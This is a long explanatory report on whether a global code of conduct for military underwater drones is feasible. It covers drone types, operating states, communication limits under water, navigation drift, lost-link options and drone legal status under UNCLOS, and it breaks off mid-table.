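# Could a global code of conduct for military underwater drones be agreed?

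## Underwater drones, their operators and what a code of conduct is

An underwater drone, or uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), travels below the surface of the sea with nobody on board. Operators steer some through a cable or with sound signals. Others, called autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), follow a programmed route and correct it from their own sensor readings. Navies use underwater drones chiefly to gather intelligence and find sea mines, and several are developing versions that lay mines or launch other weapons. More states build these drones each year, but no international code of conduct covers how navies operate them.

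In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, Furgolle (2026) traces underwater drones to the 1950s, when the University of Washington used US Navy money to build a research vehicle that could dive to 3,000 metres and run for four hours. Oceanographers and offshore oil companies drove much of the later progress. Components did not allow enough independence for complex military tasks until the second half of the 2010s, and Furgolle still describes today's autonomous drones as largely pre-programmed. This is in large part because seawater absorbs radio waves, so a commander cannot steer a distant submerged drone the way an air force steers an aerial one.

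A torpedo also moves by itself and carries no crew, but by convention a "drone" is a craft that its owner can use again, while a navy fires a torpedo only once. One-way attack drones complicate this distinction because they, too, are used only once. In *Fourth dimension of naval warfare*, Zablotskyi (2026) ranks their emergence among the biggest recent shifts in the field. The drafters of a code would have to decide whether to include them, since a rule that a drone must surface or return home after losing contact fits poorly with a craft built only to explode.

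### Sizes, speeds and tasks

Navies usually sort underwater drones by weight. The US Navy set out four classes in a 2004 master plan, and Furgolle matches them to current examples:

| Class | Typical weight | Launch point | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man-portable, including gliders | 10 to 50 kg | Boat or ship | REMUS 100 |
| Medium | About 250 kg | Ship or submarine torpedo tube | REMUS 600, over 4 m long |
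| Heavy | About 1.5 tonnes | Ship or pier | Bluefin-21 |
| Large and extra-large | 10 tonnes or more | Pier or specialised ship | Orca |

The size labels for the largest drones are loose. Australia's government calls its Ghost Shark extra-large, and Furgolle puts its weight at 3 tonnes, compared with 19 for the British Excalibur. Anduril's American Dive-LD and the Australian Speartooth are both called "large". Speartooth is 8 metres long, with an advertised range of 2,000 kilometres, according to VPK.name's *Австралия передала США автономные подлодки Speartooth*, a Russian news item. The prototype of Orca, the US Navy's extra-large drone, is about 26 metres long, according to The War Zone's *Giant Uncrewed Submarine Put Forward By Chinese Shipbuilder*. In practice, extra-large drones differ from smaller ones because they do not fit a submarine's tubes, usually leave from a pier and have the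 range to cross a sea without a mother ship. A code matters most for this class, because these drones will meet foreign ships and submarines far from anyone who can explain what they are doing.

Endurance depends mostly on the battery. At the low end, the 5-kilogram drones that a Chinese team tested as a swarm run for about eight hours and cover some 29 kilometres, according to Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash*. Gliders travel much farther on the same energy. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that vertical movement into forward travel, so it needs no propeller. Chinese state media claim that one manta-shaped drone covers hundreds of kilometres under power and thousands when gliding (Global Times, *Official Chinese media unveils world's first case of soft-body bionic manta ray*, 2026). Some drones can stay out for weeks or months in a low-energy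 mode, according to *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a paper by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Gliders are also cheap by naval standards. Furgolle puts the price of a military-grade one at around €250,000.

All of these drones are slow. Furgolle gives a normal cruising speed of 5 to 10 knots, against a top speed of 20 to 30 knots for a crewed submarine. At that cruising speed, travelling 1,000 nautical miles takes between four and eight days. A navy that sends a drone across a sea must therefore decide most of the drone's behaviour for those days before it departs.

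The 2004 plan listed nine possible missions, from oceanography to anti-submarine warfare and quick strikes on land or sea targets. Surveillance and mine clearance remain the main ones in practice. *The Dark Ocean Equation*, by Mukherjee and Grover, adds tasks that navies foresee for the extra-large class, including watching narrow straits and protecting or cutting seabed cables. Many of these missions depend on interchangeable payloads, which make it hard to tell an armed drone from an unarmed one. García García and colleagues reviewed underwater systems developed between 2019 and 2024, and for 53 per cent they could not establish whether the drone carried or could carry weapons. They had published information and time to check it. A ship's captain with a faint sonar contact has much less information, so rules that apply only to armed drones would be hard to use at sea.

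### Who operates them

The most widely quoted count of owners is out of date. In *The Growing Risk of Militarized Unmanned Submersibles*, Mathewson (2021) found that at least 55 states owned or had once owned underwater drones, and that at least 30 could make them. Later tallies measure other things. García García and colleagues identified 60 military programmes in 17 countries, but they included surface drones and left out states that buy drones without developing them. Furgolle's inventory of January 2026 lists recent military projects in 18 countries, 11 of which have a project in the extra-large class.

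These figures are compatible. Many owners have a few small mine-hunting vehicles from abroad. Croatia's navy, for example, received two REMUS drones from the United States in 2016. Probably closer to a dozen states have drones that could soon reach another country's coast unaided, and most of those states are still testing prototypes.

O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, surveyed the leading fleets for Newsweek in November. Taken with Furgolle's inventory and reports on single programmes, the survey gives this picture of ten states:

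| State | Evidence of service or use | On trial, on order, on display or only claimed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Small and medium drones; Dive-LD | Orca, about five years late |
| China | Gliders | HSU100 and AJX002, on parade in 2025; two much larger types on sea trials |
| Russia | Extent unclear | Deep-diving and under-ice designs; Poseidon |
| Australia | Ghost Shark, since April 2026 | Dozens more on order; mines and flying drones as payloads |
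| United Kingdom | Mine-hunting drones | Excalibur, an experimental craft |
| France | Mine-hunting and deep-water drones | Eight new-generation drones on order; a 10-tonne combat prototype |
| India | Extent unclear | Several designs in development |
| Ukraine | One-way attack drone | |
| Iran | Extent unclear | Nazir series |
| North Korea | Extent unclear | Haeil |

The US Navy has used underwater drones for longer than anyone and has many small ones, but it has had trouble with large ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in July 2026 that repeated setbacks had delayed Orca by around five years. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told O'Connor that the United States currently has no major operational programme for large underwater drones, though Jones thought that could change quickly. The navy is also turning to foreign designs.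 In May 2026 the Australian maker of Speartooth commissioned the first one for delivery to the United States, according to Marine Technology News' *Aussie Uncrewed Submarine Sold to US* (2026).

China has shown more of its drones but confirmed less about them. Domino Theory's *Are China's New Underwater Drones the Future of Naval Warfare?* counted two HSU100s and four AJX002s at the Beijing parade of September 2025. The AJX002 is about 20 metres long, and Naval News' *China's New Giant Underwater Drone Increases Naval Mine Threat Around Taiwan* judged it a likely minelayer. The largest Chinese drones were not in the parade. Satellite images show two types, 35 and 45 metres long, on trial off Hainan, and a ship under construction in Shanghai that seems designed to carry them, according to an analysis relayed in September 2026 by The Insider's *Китай построил первое в мире судно-носитель для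 беспилотных подводных лодок*. Covert Shores' *Chinese Navy (PLAN) Extra-Large & Extra-Extra-Large Underwater Vehicles*, a specialist site's overview, calls the programme unmatched in scale. The images are good evidence that the craft exist and go to sea, but they provide little evidence about whether crews have trained with them or whether the weapons work. Jones warns that some of the display could be misdirection.

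Australia's Ghost Shark is the clearest case of an extra-large drone in naval service. The government signed a five-year contract for it, worth A$1.7 billion, in September 2025 (Australian Department of Defence, *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles*, 2025). By April 2026 the navy had a dedicated unit to operate it (Army Recognition, *Australian Navy Fields Ghost Shark XL-AUV*). The craft is further along than its weapons. Ministers disclosed only in October 2026 that it will carry up to 12 sea mines, or flying drones with four-kilogram explosive charges (Libertad Digital, *Australia arma sus drones submarinos Ghost Shark*, 2026).

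Britain and France have working mine-hunting drones and treat their larger craft as experimental. In India, Mukherjee and Grover are still arguing for dedicated funding for Jalkapi, a domestic programme. Ukraine, whose navy is much smaller than any of these, attacked a Russian submarine in the Black Sea with an underwater drone in December 2025. Russia and North Korea claim to have nuclear-armed drones, but in July 2026 President Putin described Russia's Poseidon as being in its "final stage", which suggests it was not yet in regular service.

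### Treaties, codes, measures and norms

Governments that want to restrain one another at sea can choose among several instruments, which differ mainly in what governments must give up.

A treaty binds its parties under international law. Bodansky's *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, which discusses the Paris climate agreement, observes that a binding agreement signals a stronger commitment, particularly when a legislature has to approve it. But a state that joins takes on a legal duty it cannot easily drop, and its government often faces a hard vote at home. The United States, for example, has never ratified the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS).

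A code of conduct is a written set of rules that states adopt voluntarily. *Soft Law* (Thürer, 2009) places codes between law and mere moral or political guidance, because their drafters deliberately make them non-binding but still expect states to follow them. A state that breaks a code damages its reputation and loses the trust of other navies, but no court can hold it liable for the breach alone.

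Confidence-building measures are narrower. Each is an agreed step, such as a notice, a signal or a hotline, that lowers the risk of war by accident or misreading but requires a state to give up some secrecy or freedom of action. For example, states have used the UN Register of Conventional Arms since the early 1990s to report their arms imports and exports each year, and 168 had done so at least once by the end of 2024. Most underwater drones fall outside the register. Its warship category covers vessels of 500 tonnes or more, and lighter ones only if they carry longer-range missiles or torpedoes. García García and colleagues found no drone of known weight above 500 tonnes.

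A norm is a shared expectation about proper behaviour, written or unwritten. A state that follows one gives up an option that less scrupulous rivals may keep. A norm can start with simple declarations. Several states have pledged not to test missiles by destroying satellites, and the UN General Assembly has backed the idea in a resolution. Secure World Foundation's *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms* (2023) examines whether such pledges could become law.

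A United Nations paper on non-binding agreements notes that they can still have legal effects. This complicates the usual case for codes, which is that joining one commits a state to little. A navy's lawyers will know this, and may resist a sentence in a voluntary code almost as hard as they would in a treaty if they think a court or a rival might later cite it against the navy. Codes also overlap with confidence-building measures, which they can contain, and with norms, which may develop if enough navies follow a code.

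### The zones of the sea

Any code would have to fit within UNCLOS, which divides the sea by distance from a baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. Miller Thomson's *UNCLOS Maritime Zones definitions* (2024), a law firm's summary, and Tufts University's *Maritime Zones* cover the main divisions:

| Zone | Extent | What the coastal state controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal waters | Landward of the baseline | Full sovereignty |
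| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | Sovereignty over water, airspace and seabed, subject to foreign ships' right of innocent passage |
| Contiguous zone | Up to 24 nautical miles | Enforcement of customs, tax, immigration and sanitary laws |
| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 nautical miles | Resources; other states keep freedom of navigation |
| Continental shelf | Seabed to 200 nautical miles, in places further | Seabed resources |
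| High seas and deep ocean floor | Beyond national zones | No state's sovereignty |

A drone that leaves port at 10 knots and heads straight out to sea passes from internal waters to the high seas in about 20 hours. Its operator's rights change several times on the way, and the operator may have no chance to send it new orders.

### What a code would have to contain

Mathewson asked in 2021 whether an underwater drone shares its state's immunity from seizure, and whether it may enter another country's territorial sea at all. Five years later, Mukherjee and Grover still find navies' thinking on human authorisation, attribution (establishing whose drone it was) and escalation running behind the technology. There is no code specific to military underwater drones that answers these questions. One that did would need at least six parts:

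- command: who is responsible for a drone, and what it must do when contact with its operator fails;
- legal status: whether it counts as a warship, as some other government vessel or as mere equipment, and who may pick it up;
- encounters: how drones, ships and submarines keep clear of one another, including near seabed cables;
- weapons: what a drone may carry, and which decisions a person must make;
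- checking: how other states could learn that a navy had broken the rules, and whose drone was involved;
- adoption: which states would have to join for the code to be worth having, and where they would negotiate it.

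## How navies command drones under water, and where control fails

The duties a code can place on a commander depend on how much contact the commander has with a drone after it dives. If a headquarters ashore wants to turn back a drone that is approaching a strait, it sends the order by satellite to a ship or buoy near the drone. A modem there converts the order into pulses of sound, and a second modem on the drone converts the pulses back into data, which it checks for errors. The drone changes course and sends an acknowledgement by the same route. The satellite part of the journey takes about a second, and nearly all of the delay occurs in the water.

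### Why radio fails

Seawater conducts electricity, so a radio wave drives small currents in it and loses energy to them. Engineers measure the loss by skin depth, the distance over which the wave's strength falls to about 37 per cent. Skin depth is one divided by the rate of absorption, which Aman, Al-Kuwari and colleagues (2022), in *Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication*, give as √(πfμσ), where f is the frequency, μ the water's magnetic permeability and σ its conductivity. With a typical seawater conductivity of 4 siemens per metre, a 20-kilohertz signal has a skin depth of about 1.8 metres. At 20 metres, roughly the greatest depth at which a submarine can receive the signal, less than a billionth of its power remains. At 1 megahertz, in the AM radio band, the skin depth is only 25 centimetres.

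Lower frequencies reach deeper. At 76 hertz, which the US Navy used to signal its submarines until 2004, the skin depth is about 29 metres. But according to Aman and colleagues, the American transmitter needed an antenna more than 25 kilometres long, and it worked only one way. Such systems carry so little data that navies use them mainly to tell a submarine to rise to a shallower depth for a fuller message. A drone could receive such a signal but could never carry the equipment to answer it.

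### Sound, light and the surface

Sound, which travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 metres per second, is the only practical way to send data more than about 100 metres under water. The sea absorbs high frequencies much faster than low ones. By the formula in Stojanovic's *Signal Processing for Underwater Communications*, absorption over 40 kilometres halves the power of a 1-kilohertz tone but leaves less than one part in 50,000 of a 10-kilohertz tone. A long-range link therefore has to use a narrow band of low frequencies, which can carry only a little data.

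Sound also bends as temperature and pressure change with depth, so signals don't reach some areas. Echoes from the surface and the seabed arrive late and blur the signal. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a trial in which an operator on a ship sent commands through a surface buoy. One drone then dived to 40 metres to measure how the speed of sound varied with depth, and used the result to choose the best depth for communication. A drone on a military mission might need to be at a different depth, where signals carry less well.

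Light carries far more data than sound, but only over very short distances. Aman and colleagues report optical link speeds of 1 gigabit per second over 2 metres and 1 megabit per second over 25 metres, with a maximum range of around 100 metres. The two ends must point at each other, and murky water scatters the beam. Optical links suit a drone that is docking or passing files to another vehicle.

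The last option is ordinary radio, which a drone can use if it surfaces, raises a mast, tows an antenna near the surface or releases a buoy. Furgolle considers none of these methods particularly suitable for small drones.

| Link | Range | Data rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very-low-frequency radio, receiving only | Worldwide, to a depth of about 20 m | Low | None from listening, but the drone must stay shallow |
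| Sound | 1 to 10 km | About 10 kbit/s | Hydrophones nearby can hear the sender |
| Sound | 10 to 100 km | About 1 kbit/s | Hydrophones over a wide area can hear the sender |
| Light | Under 100 m | 1 Mbit/s or more at up to 25 m | Low, because the beam is short and narrow |
| Mast, buoy or surfacing | Worldwide by satellite | Much higher than sound | Radar, cameras and radio direction-finders can spot it |

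The risk of detection often decides which link a navy will use. Shinego, Menas and colleagues (2001), in *Underwater Acoustic Data Communications for Autonomous Platform Command, Control and Communications*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, suggest that an eavesdropper may have an easier job than the intended receiver, because the eavesdropper only has to notice the signal, not decode it. They describe ways to hide the signal, such as a narrow beam or a waveform that imitates whales or breaking waves. Strachan (2026), in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains*, imagines another solution, in which a large drone detects a submarine, stays silent and releases a small drone that surfaces to radio the report. Two companies demonstrated this kind of relay in 2022.

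Underwater drones are often meant to operate out of contact. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), which considers a war over Taiwan, favours drones that act autonomously while submerged and stay silent to remain hidden. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor argue in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that physics sharply limits networks of undersea sensors and weapons, and that stealth will matter more than connectivity. Some planners instead expect AI to link these sensors and weapons into "kill webs" and make the sea as transparent as a modern land battlefield. If Jones and Victor are right, better AI will mostly let drones do more without supervision. A rule requiring frequent contact would then make the drones much less stealthy, and the states operating them would probably reject it.

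### An order and a picture at 40 kilometres

Suppose the drone approaching the strait is 40 kilometres from the nearest buoy, with a link of 1 kilobit per second. Sound takes about 27 seconds to cover that distance. A short order, such as a new 20-byte waypoint, takes a fraction of a second to transmit, so the operator could have an acknowledgement in just under a minute. In that time, a drone travelling at 5 to 10 knots would move 140 to 280 metres.

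A sonar image takes much longer to send. An image of 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, needs about 13 minutes, plus 27 seconds for the signal to travel. Even if the operator replies at once, the drone will have gone 2 to 4 kilometres before the answer arrives.

Shinego and colleagues compiled published sea tests, which provide a check on the assumed data rate. They compared the tests with a supposed design rule that range in kilometres multiplied by kilobits per second should come to 100, and found that this figure was "more of a limit" than a typical result. The example comes to 40, well within that limit. Even at the limit, a 40-kilometre link would carry 2.5 kilobits per second, and the image would take over five minutes to send.

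The limit comes from 2001, but later figures mostly agree with it. Aman and colleagues list 0.6 to 3 kilobits per second for ranges of 28 to 120 kilometres. The survey *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives a higher figure, about 10 kilobits per second for ranges of 5 to 100 kilometres. At 100 kilometres that would be ten times the limit, so the figure is best read as a rough category. Working equipment can be much slower. The modems in *Is DRL-based MAC Ready for Underwater Acoustic Networks?* (2026) ran at 100 bits per second, with a pause of about five seconds between transmissions. At that rate the image would take more than two hours.

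An operator within acoustic range can stop a drone fairly quickly but cannot easily see what it has found before deciding whether to stop it. A code could reasonably require a working recall signal when a ship or buoy is nearby. It could not require a person to examine the evidence for each decision unless the drone waited or surfaced. On an ocean crossing, there may be nobody within 40 kilometres. Stojanovic cites links of about 10 bits per second over 3,000 kilometres, but sound takes 33 minutes to travel that far.

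### How a drone drifts over a boundary

Satellite navigation also depends on radio, so a submerged drone cannot use it. The drone has to estimate its position by dead reckoning, using its measured speed and heading to calculate how far it has moved from a known point, and in which direction. Small errors accumulate until something corrects them. Furgolle lists several aids that have improved navigation, including better inertial sensors, fixed acoustic beacons and Doppler sonar, which measures speed from the change in pitch of an echo. Furgolle still regards navigation as a crucial problem for drones that do more than follow a programmed path.

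A drone travelling 300 nautical miles along a foreign coast at 5 knots would take 60 hours. If its planned route ran 14 nautical miles from the baseline, 2 miles outside the territorial sea, a heading error of half a degree towards the coast would bring it about 2.6 miles closer in by the end of the trip, putting it over the boundary. An undetected current pushing it towards land at a tenth of a knot would add another 6 miles over the 60 hours. The drone would then be about 5.4 miles from the baseline, while its log would record 14.

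These error rates are assumptions for illustration. A good system can do much better in shallow water, where Doppler sonar can measure the drone's speed against the seabed. A cheap drone in deep water could do worse. At the assumed rates, the drone crosses the boundary after about 14 hours. To stay outside, it must surface for a satellite fix before then or take a route farther from the coast.

A code could set a minimum distance from the boundary or a maximum time between position fixes. Navies would probably find the distance easier to accept, because surfacing for a fix exposes the drone. The distance would have to vary with the length of the trip and the quality of the navigation system, since a fixed margin of 2 miles would be too small for some drones. The example also shows that a government could sincerely deny an intrusion that had in fact happened.

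### What a navy decides before launch

According to *The Ghost Armada Problem*, a commentator's newsletter, planning for an autonomous system means specifying which decisions need approval, which ones a commander may delegate, and what the system does when it can't get an answer. For an underwater drone, this involves at least five sets of instructions.

The route is the most straightforward part of a drone's instructions. Shinego and colleagues sketch a ten-hour mission as 600 waypoints, each with a position, a depth and a short instruction. The whole plan is 12 kilobytes, so sending a complete replacement would take about a minute and a half at 1 kilobit per second, or 16 minutes at 100 bits per second. Planners can also mark areas that the drone must never enter, but it can still stray into them if its navigation is inaccurate.

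Rules for contacts tell the drone what to do when it detects something, for example to keep its distance, stop, record the object or follow it. Abort conditions end the mission when the drone itself has a problem, such as a leak, a weak battery or a failed sensor. Another useful condition would end the mission when the drone's estimated navigation error exceeded its distance from a boundary. Authority to use force applies to armed drones. US policy already requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to a Pentagon directive quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*.

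Lost-link behaviour is the hardest of the five to settle. For an aerial drone, losing contact is usually an emergency. Under water, silence is normal, so the term needs a definition based on time, such as a missed appointment to report. The drone may be unable to establish why the appointment failed. The buoy may have sunk, a rival may be jamming the link, or the drone may simply be in an acoustic shadow. Its programmers can choose among several responses:

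| Response | Advantage to the operator | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | The drone finishes its task and stays hidden | Nobody can stop it if the political situation changes |
| Wait in a set area | The operator knows where to look | It uses up the battery and may alarm others nearby |
| Surface and call | Contact and position are restored | Ships may hit it, and a rival may find it |
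| Return to a recovery point | The mission ends in a predictable way | Navigation error keeps growing on the way back |
| Settle on the seabed | The drone saves energy and stays hidden | It may resemble a mine or lie near a cable |

NATO leans towards letting drones carry on after they lose contact. In September 2025 it launched a network to connect crewed and uncrewed craft under water, and Moutso explains in *Disruptive Underwater Unmanned Vehicle (UUV) Technologies in the Future Fleet* that the design lets drones continue their missions when disconnected. A code that told every drone to abort after losing contact would conflict with that approach. A rule that let unarmed drones continue along their programmed route but required armed ones to withdraw might have a better chance. The operator could follow this rule because it knows which kind it has launched, although a foreign captain could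 not check whether a drone was armed.

All of this relies on officers who understand what they have authorised. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume poor or no connectivity in most future operations, and treats using autonomous systems responsibly as a separate problem from buying them. Captain James Clark, who commands a US naval special warfare task force, said at a conference that he expects humans to keep telling the machine what to do and how, but thinks trust has to extend down to the individual operator (Pereira, 2026, *SOF Week 2026*).

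### How control fails

Ordinary noise can break an acoustic link. Shinego and colleagues describe a demonstration at Seneca Lake in New York in which floating sonobuoys received data by sound and passed it on by radio, until passing ships drowned out the signal. Tests of powerful sonar nearby had the same effect. For mine-hunting, their report recommends a short status message every one to ten minutes, because with longer gaps a drone could be lost without anyone realising. A drone crossing a sea might report twice a day. If it travels at 5 knots and misses a report, it could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 11,000 square nautical miles.

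Drift makes the search harder because the drone's last known position may be wrong. It also causes errors in the locations the drone records. A navy that mapped a suspicious object 5 miles from its true location might send a second drone into waters it meant to avoid.

A drone can also mistake one object for another. Furgolle finds that software for recognising objects under water still lags behind its equivalents on land and in the air, and a small drone has little room or power for better sensors. It might classify a fishing net as seabed, or a crewed submarine as a whale. Since a person cannot review the image in time, the cautious instruction is to keep away from anything the drone cannot identify. That works well for a survey but makes little sense for drones sent to follow unidentified submarines, so navies will want exceptions for those.

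Some interference is deliberate. Aman and colleagues review attacks on underwater links, including jamming, eavesdropping and spoofing, in which an attacker sends a false message that appears to come from the operator. Researchers have already demonstrated such attacks. Spoofing is a particular problem for a code because a drone that obeyed a forged order could break the rules without any decision by its own navy. Authentication reduces the risk, but a government might still blame a forged order for an action it had ordered itself.

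A drone cannot carry out its instructions if it is disabled, for example because its battery has run down, it has flooded or it is tangled in a net. Designers can fit a weight that drops when the power fails, so that the drone floats to the surface. It then drifts, covering 24 nautical miles a day in a 1-knot current. The owner may want to recover it quietly, but a public notice would help ships in the area. Another state may reach it first, as Iran did with an Anduril drone in the Gulf. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* discussed that loss in September 2026 as a possible source of intelligence for China.

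### Many operators in the same water

These failures will matter more as navies use more drones. In *Mike Horowitz Testimony* (2026), Horowitz told a US congressional commission that China was pursuing both larger undersea craft and smaller, cheaper ones, in line with a wider move towards large numbers of cheap systems. According to Moutso, more than 300 uncrewed platforms of all kinds took part in one NATO exercise in 2025.

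Drones in the same stretch of water share one sound channel. Suppose they are all within 10 kilometres of one another and each sends a 19-byte status report at 100 bits per second. A report takes 1.5 seconds to send and up to another 6.7 seconds to clear the area. If the drones take turns, about 70 of them can report within ten minutes. Better scheduling can overlap some messages, but only if all the drones use the same scheme. Rival navies would have no such arrangement and could jam one another by accident.

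Friendly navies avoid collisions through waterspace management, in which an authority assigns each submerged craft an area, a depth band and a period. Moutso notes that drones without underwater communications or collision-avoidance systems still need careful waterspace management. Navigation error determines how much room each drone needs. The drone on the coastal route ended up 8.6 miles off course, so if it could drift either way, it would need a corridor more than 17 miles wide by the end of its trip. Depth is easier to control, because a pressure sensor measures it directly and the error does not build up in the same way. Separating drones by depth is therefore more dependable than separating them by area, except in shallow seas, where there is little depth to divide.

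Moutso describes JANUS, a digital language standardised by NATO that lets underwater devices from different countries exchange basic messages by sound. Drones can use it to broadcast their presence, their intentions or an emergency, though a drone on a secret mission would stay silent. *A Survey of Rate-optimal Power Domain NOMA with Enabling Technologies* (2019) puts the range of NATO's acoustic standard at up to 10 kilometres. If a submarine at 20 knots and a drone at 10 knots headed straight for each other, a broadcast at that distance would give about 11 minutes' warning.

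Waterspace management works within an alliance because the members are willing to tell a common authority roughly where their submarines are. Rivals are unwilling to do so, since even a request to keep an area clear could reveal where a navy plans to operate. A global code could perhaps borrow depth bands for busy straits, or temporary areas for announced exercises, but the United States and China could not be expected to file their drones' routes with a shared office.

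Furgolle observes that most navies have based their trials largely on commercial products, whose components often use proprietary interfaces, so a navy may need the manufacturer's engineers to change how its drone behaves. Even if a company employee loads the mission or monitors the link, someone in the navy must still answer for the settings. A code could require each state to make a named officer responsible for them before launch. This would take little effort and would prevent the navy and the company from blaming each other after an incident.

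Headquarters may also be the last to hear about an incident. Suppose a drone that reports every 12 hours passes close to a foreign frigate an hour after its latest report. The frigate's captain can inform the government within minutes, but the drone's owner will hear nothing from the drone for another 11 hours, and the first report may be a few lines of text with no image. Until then, the owner cannot give the other government the explanation it is demanding. A hotline would still help, because the owner could at least confirm, if willing, that it had a drone in the area. But the owner could not comply with a code that required an immediate account of what happened. A deadline tied to the drone's next scheduled contact would be more realistic.

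### Whether limited contact is really a problem

One can reasonably argue that navies have long managed this situation with submarines. Submarines on patrol listen to broadcasts but rarely reply, because a transmission or a raised mast can reveal them. Their captains act for long periods on orders received before departure, and governments have accepted the risk. On this view, a pre-programmed drone should be safer still, because fatigue, fear and career ambition don't affect it, and engineers can test its responses many times before it goes to sea.

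Underwater drones resemble submarines in how they communicate, but they have no captain to exercise judgement. A captain who hears a distress call or news of a ceasefire can see that the old orders no longer fit, whereas a drone has only the responses its programmers prepared. Navies can also send cheap drones to places where they would hesitate to risk a submarine and its crew, so encounters are likely to become more frequent.

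The argument from predictability is stronger while most drones remain largely pre-programmed. It will weaken as developers add AI that adapts during the mission, because even the owner will find the drone's behaviour harder to forecast. Predictability also helps foreign captains only if they know how the drone is programmed. Navies could publish some of this with little risk, such as how a drone gives way to a ship, but they have good reason to keep secret what it does when it loses contact. A rival who knew that it surfaces could jam the link and wait to collect it.

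## The legal status of an underwater drone and the right to seize one

Whether a rival may lawfully collect a drone that has surfaced depends on the drone's legal status. If it is a warship, other states must leave it alone in peacetime, and it may cross foreign territorial waters on the surface. If it is only naval equipment, its owner can still claim immunity for it but may have no right to send it through those waters. UNCLOS does not settle a drone's status, because the states that negotiated it were thinking of crewed ships. If a code did not define that status either, each navy would decide for itself when the rules applied.

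In *Caught in the Undertow*, Baker (2025) argues that such gaps let a state use drones against a rival with few legal consequences. They also make escalation harder to predict, because the state that sends the drone may misjudge how its target will respond.

### The warship test

Under Article 29 of UNCLOS, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list, and have a crew under regular armed forces discipline. The rules on officers and crews go back to a 1907 Hague convention on turning merchant ships into warships, according to the University of Queensland's *Uncrewed military platforms*. According to a 2024 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute, the law reserves some rights for warships to make clear who is accountable and to help keep navies from attacking civilian vessels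 by mistake.

A naval drone belongs to the armed forces, and its owner can paint marks on it, although nobody can read them while it is submerged. A navy can also name an officer ashore as its commander. The crew requirement is harder to meet. Under the US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations, a crew may man a craft "by remote or other means". Lee's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Reassessing Coastal State Rights and Jurisdiction under UNCLOS*, reports that most of the experts behind the Newport Manual on naval warfare agree that the crew need not be on board.

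Some lawyers whom Lee cites are stricter. They think the law requires "contemporaneous human sentience", meaning that someone is aware of what the ship is doing while it does it. An operator steering a surface drone by radio probably passes that test. But a drone that crosses a sea on a programmed route and reports twice a day has nobody attending to it for most of the trip. Oddly, a drone could then be a warship while an operator steered it out of harbour and stop being one when it dived.

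Lee would rather not extend the definition of a warship to drones, because states already use force more readily against uncrewed craft than crewed ones. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone but spared a patrol aircraft with 35 people on board. If drones counted as warships and states kept shooting at them, Lee argues, the immunity of crewed warships would weaken too. Navies have a reason to want drones classed as warships, since only warships may exercise belligerent rights in wartime, but a peacetime code can leave that question open.

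### Ship, vessel or equipment

A warship must first be a ship, but UNCLOS defines neither "ship" nor "vessel". Other conventions do, each for its own purpose. *Contemporary Legal Challenges Posed by Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment*, a presentation by Park, the Royal Navy's head of legal affairs, compares two of these definitions. The 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs) cover any watercraft "capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". The 1973 convention on pollution from ships covers vessels of every type, including submersibles. An underwater drone easily fits the pollution definition. Under the COLREGs definition, an Orca with a full payload bay is transporting something, but a glider that carries only its own instruments is a doubtful case.

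An underwater drone's legal status depends a good deal on the state that registers it. Lee notes that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has left states wide discretion in this area, and that one state's register includes floating power stations. When the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, asked about a cargo ship of more than 500 tons with nobody on board, 17 of 19 national respondents answered that it would or probably would be a ship under their law. Those answers are weak evidence about a 50-kilogram glider.

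Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, find that Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all treat uncrewed craft as ships at least some of the time. Britain registered 23 of them in 2021. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian court ruled that a vessel needs no crew on board. Fletcher and colleagues do not think this practice is common enough to establish a rule of customary law. RSIS argues that Article 94 of UNCLOS requires ships to have crews, but Lee reads it as requiring flag states to regulate crewing, with no minimum number of people on board.

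Ship status also brings duties, such as keeping a lookout and helping people in distress. The United States considers that the duty of rescue applies to uncrewed craft, according to Fletcher and colleagues, but a submerged drone would seldom detect that anyone needed help.

Another approach is to treat a drone as part of the ship that launched it. CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* (2024) lists "accessory" to a conventional warship as a possible status, alongside warship and non-commercial government vessel. Lawyers often compare such a drone to a warship's helicopter, which serves as one of the ship's sensors while the ship passes through a foreign archipelago. Lee would limit the comparison to drones that stay tied to the ship's operations, for example by exchanging data with it in real time. A mine-hunting vehicle on a cable meets that condition, but most drones on long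 missions do not, and extra-large ones usually have no mother ship.

A drone that is neither a ship nor part of one is still state property. Lee argues that state ownership and military use are enough for immunity, relying partly on a UN convention that protects state property "of a military character". The convention gives this argument some support, but it has too few ratifications to be in force. Its articles on property also restrain only courts, and a navy that lifts a drone out of the water is not enforcing a judgment. Simon McKenzie, an Australian legal scholar, has suggested that a drone that doesn't qualify as a ship could in some cases lose its immunity.

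Under the US handbook, all navy drones are sovereign property, but only those "flagged as a ship" have navigational rights of their own. It says the United States may exercise its rights "with" small craft, wording that avoids the question of whether they are ships.

| Status | What the owner must show | Immunity from seizure | Passage through a foreign territorial sea |
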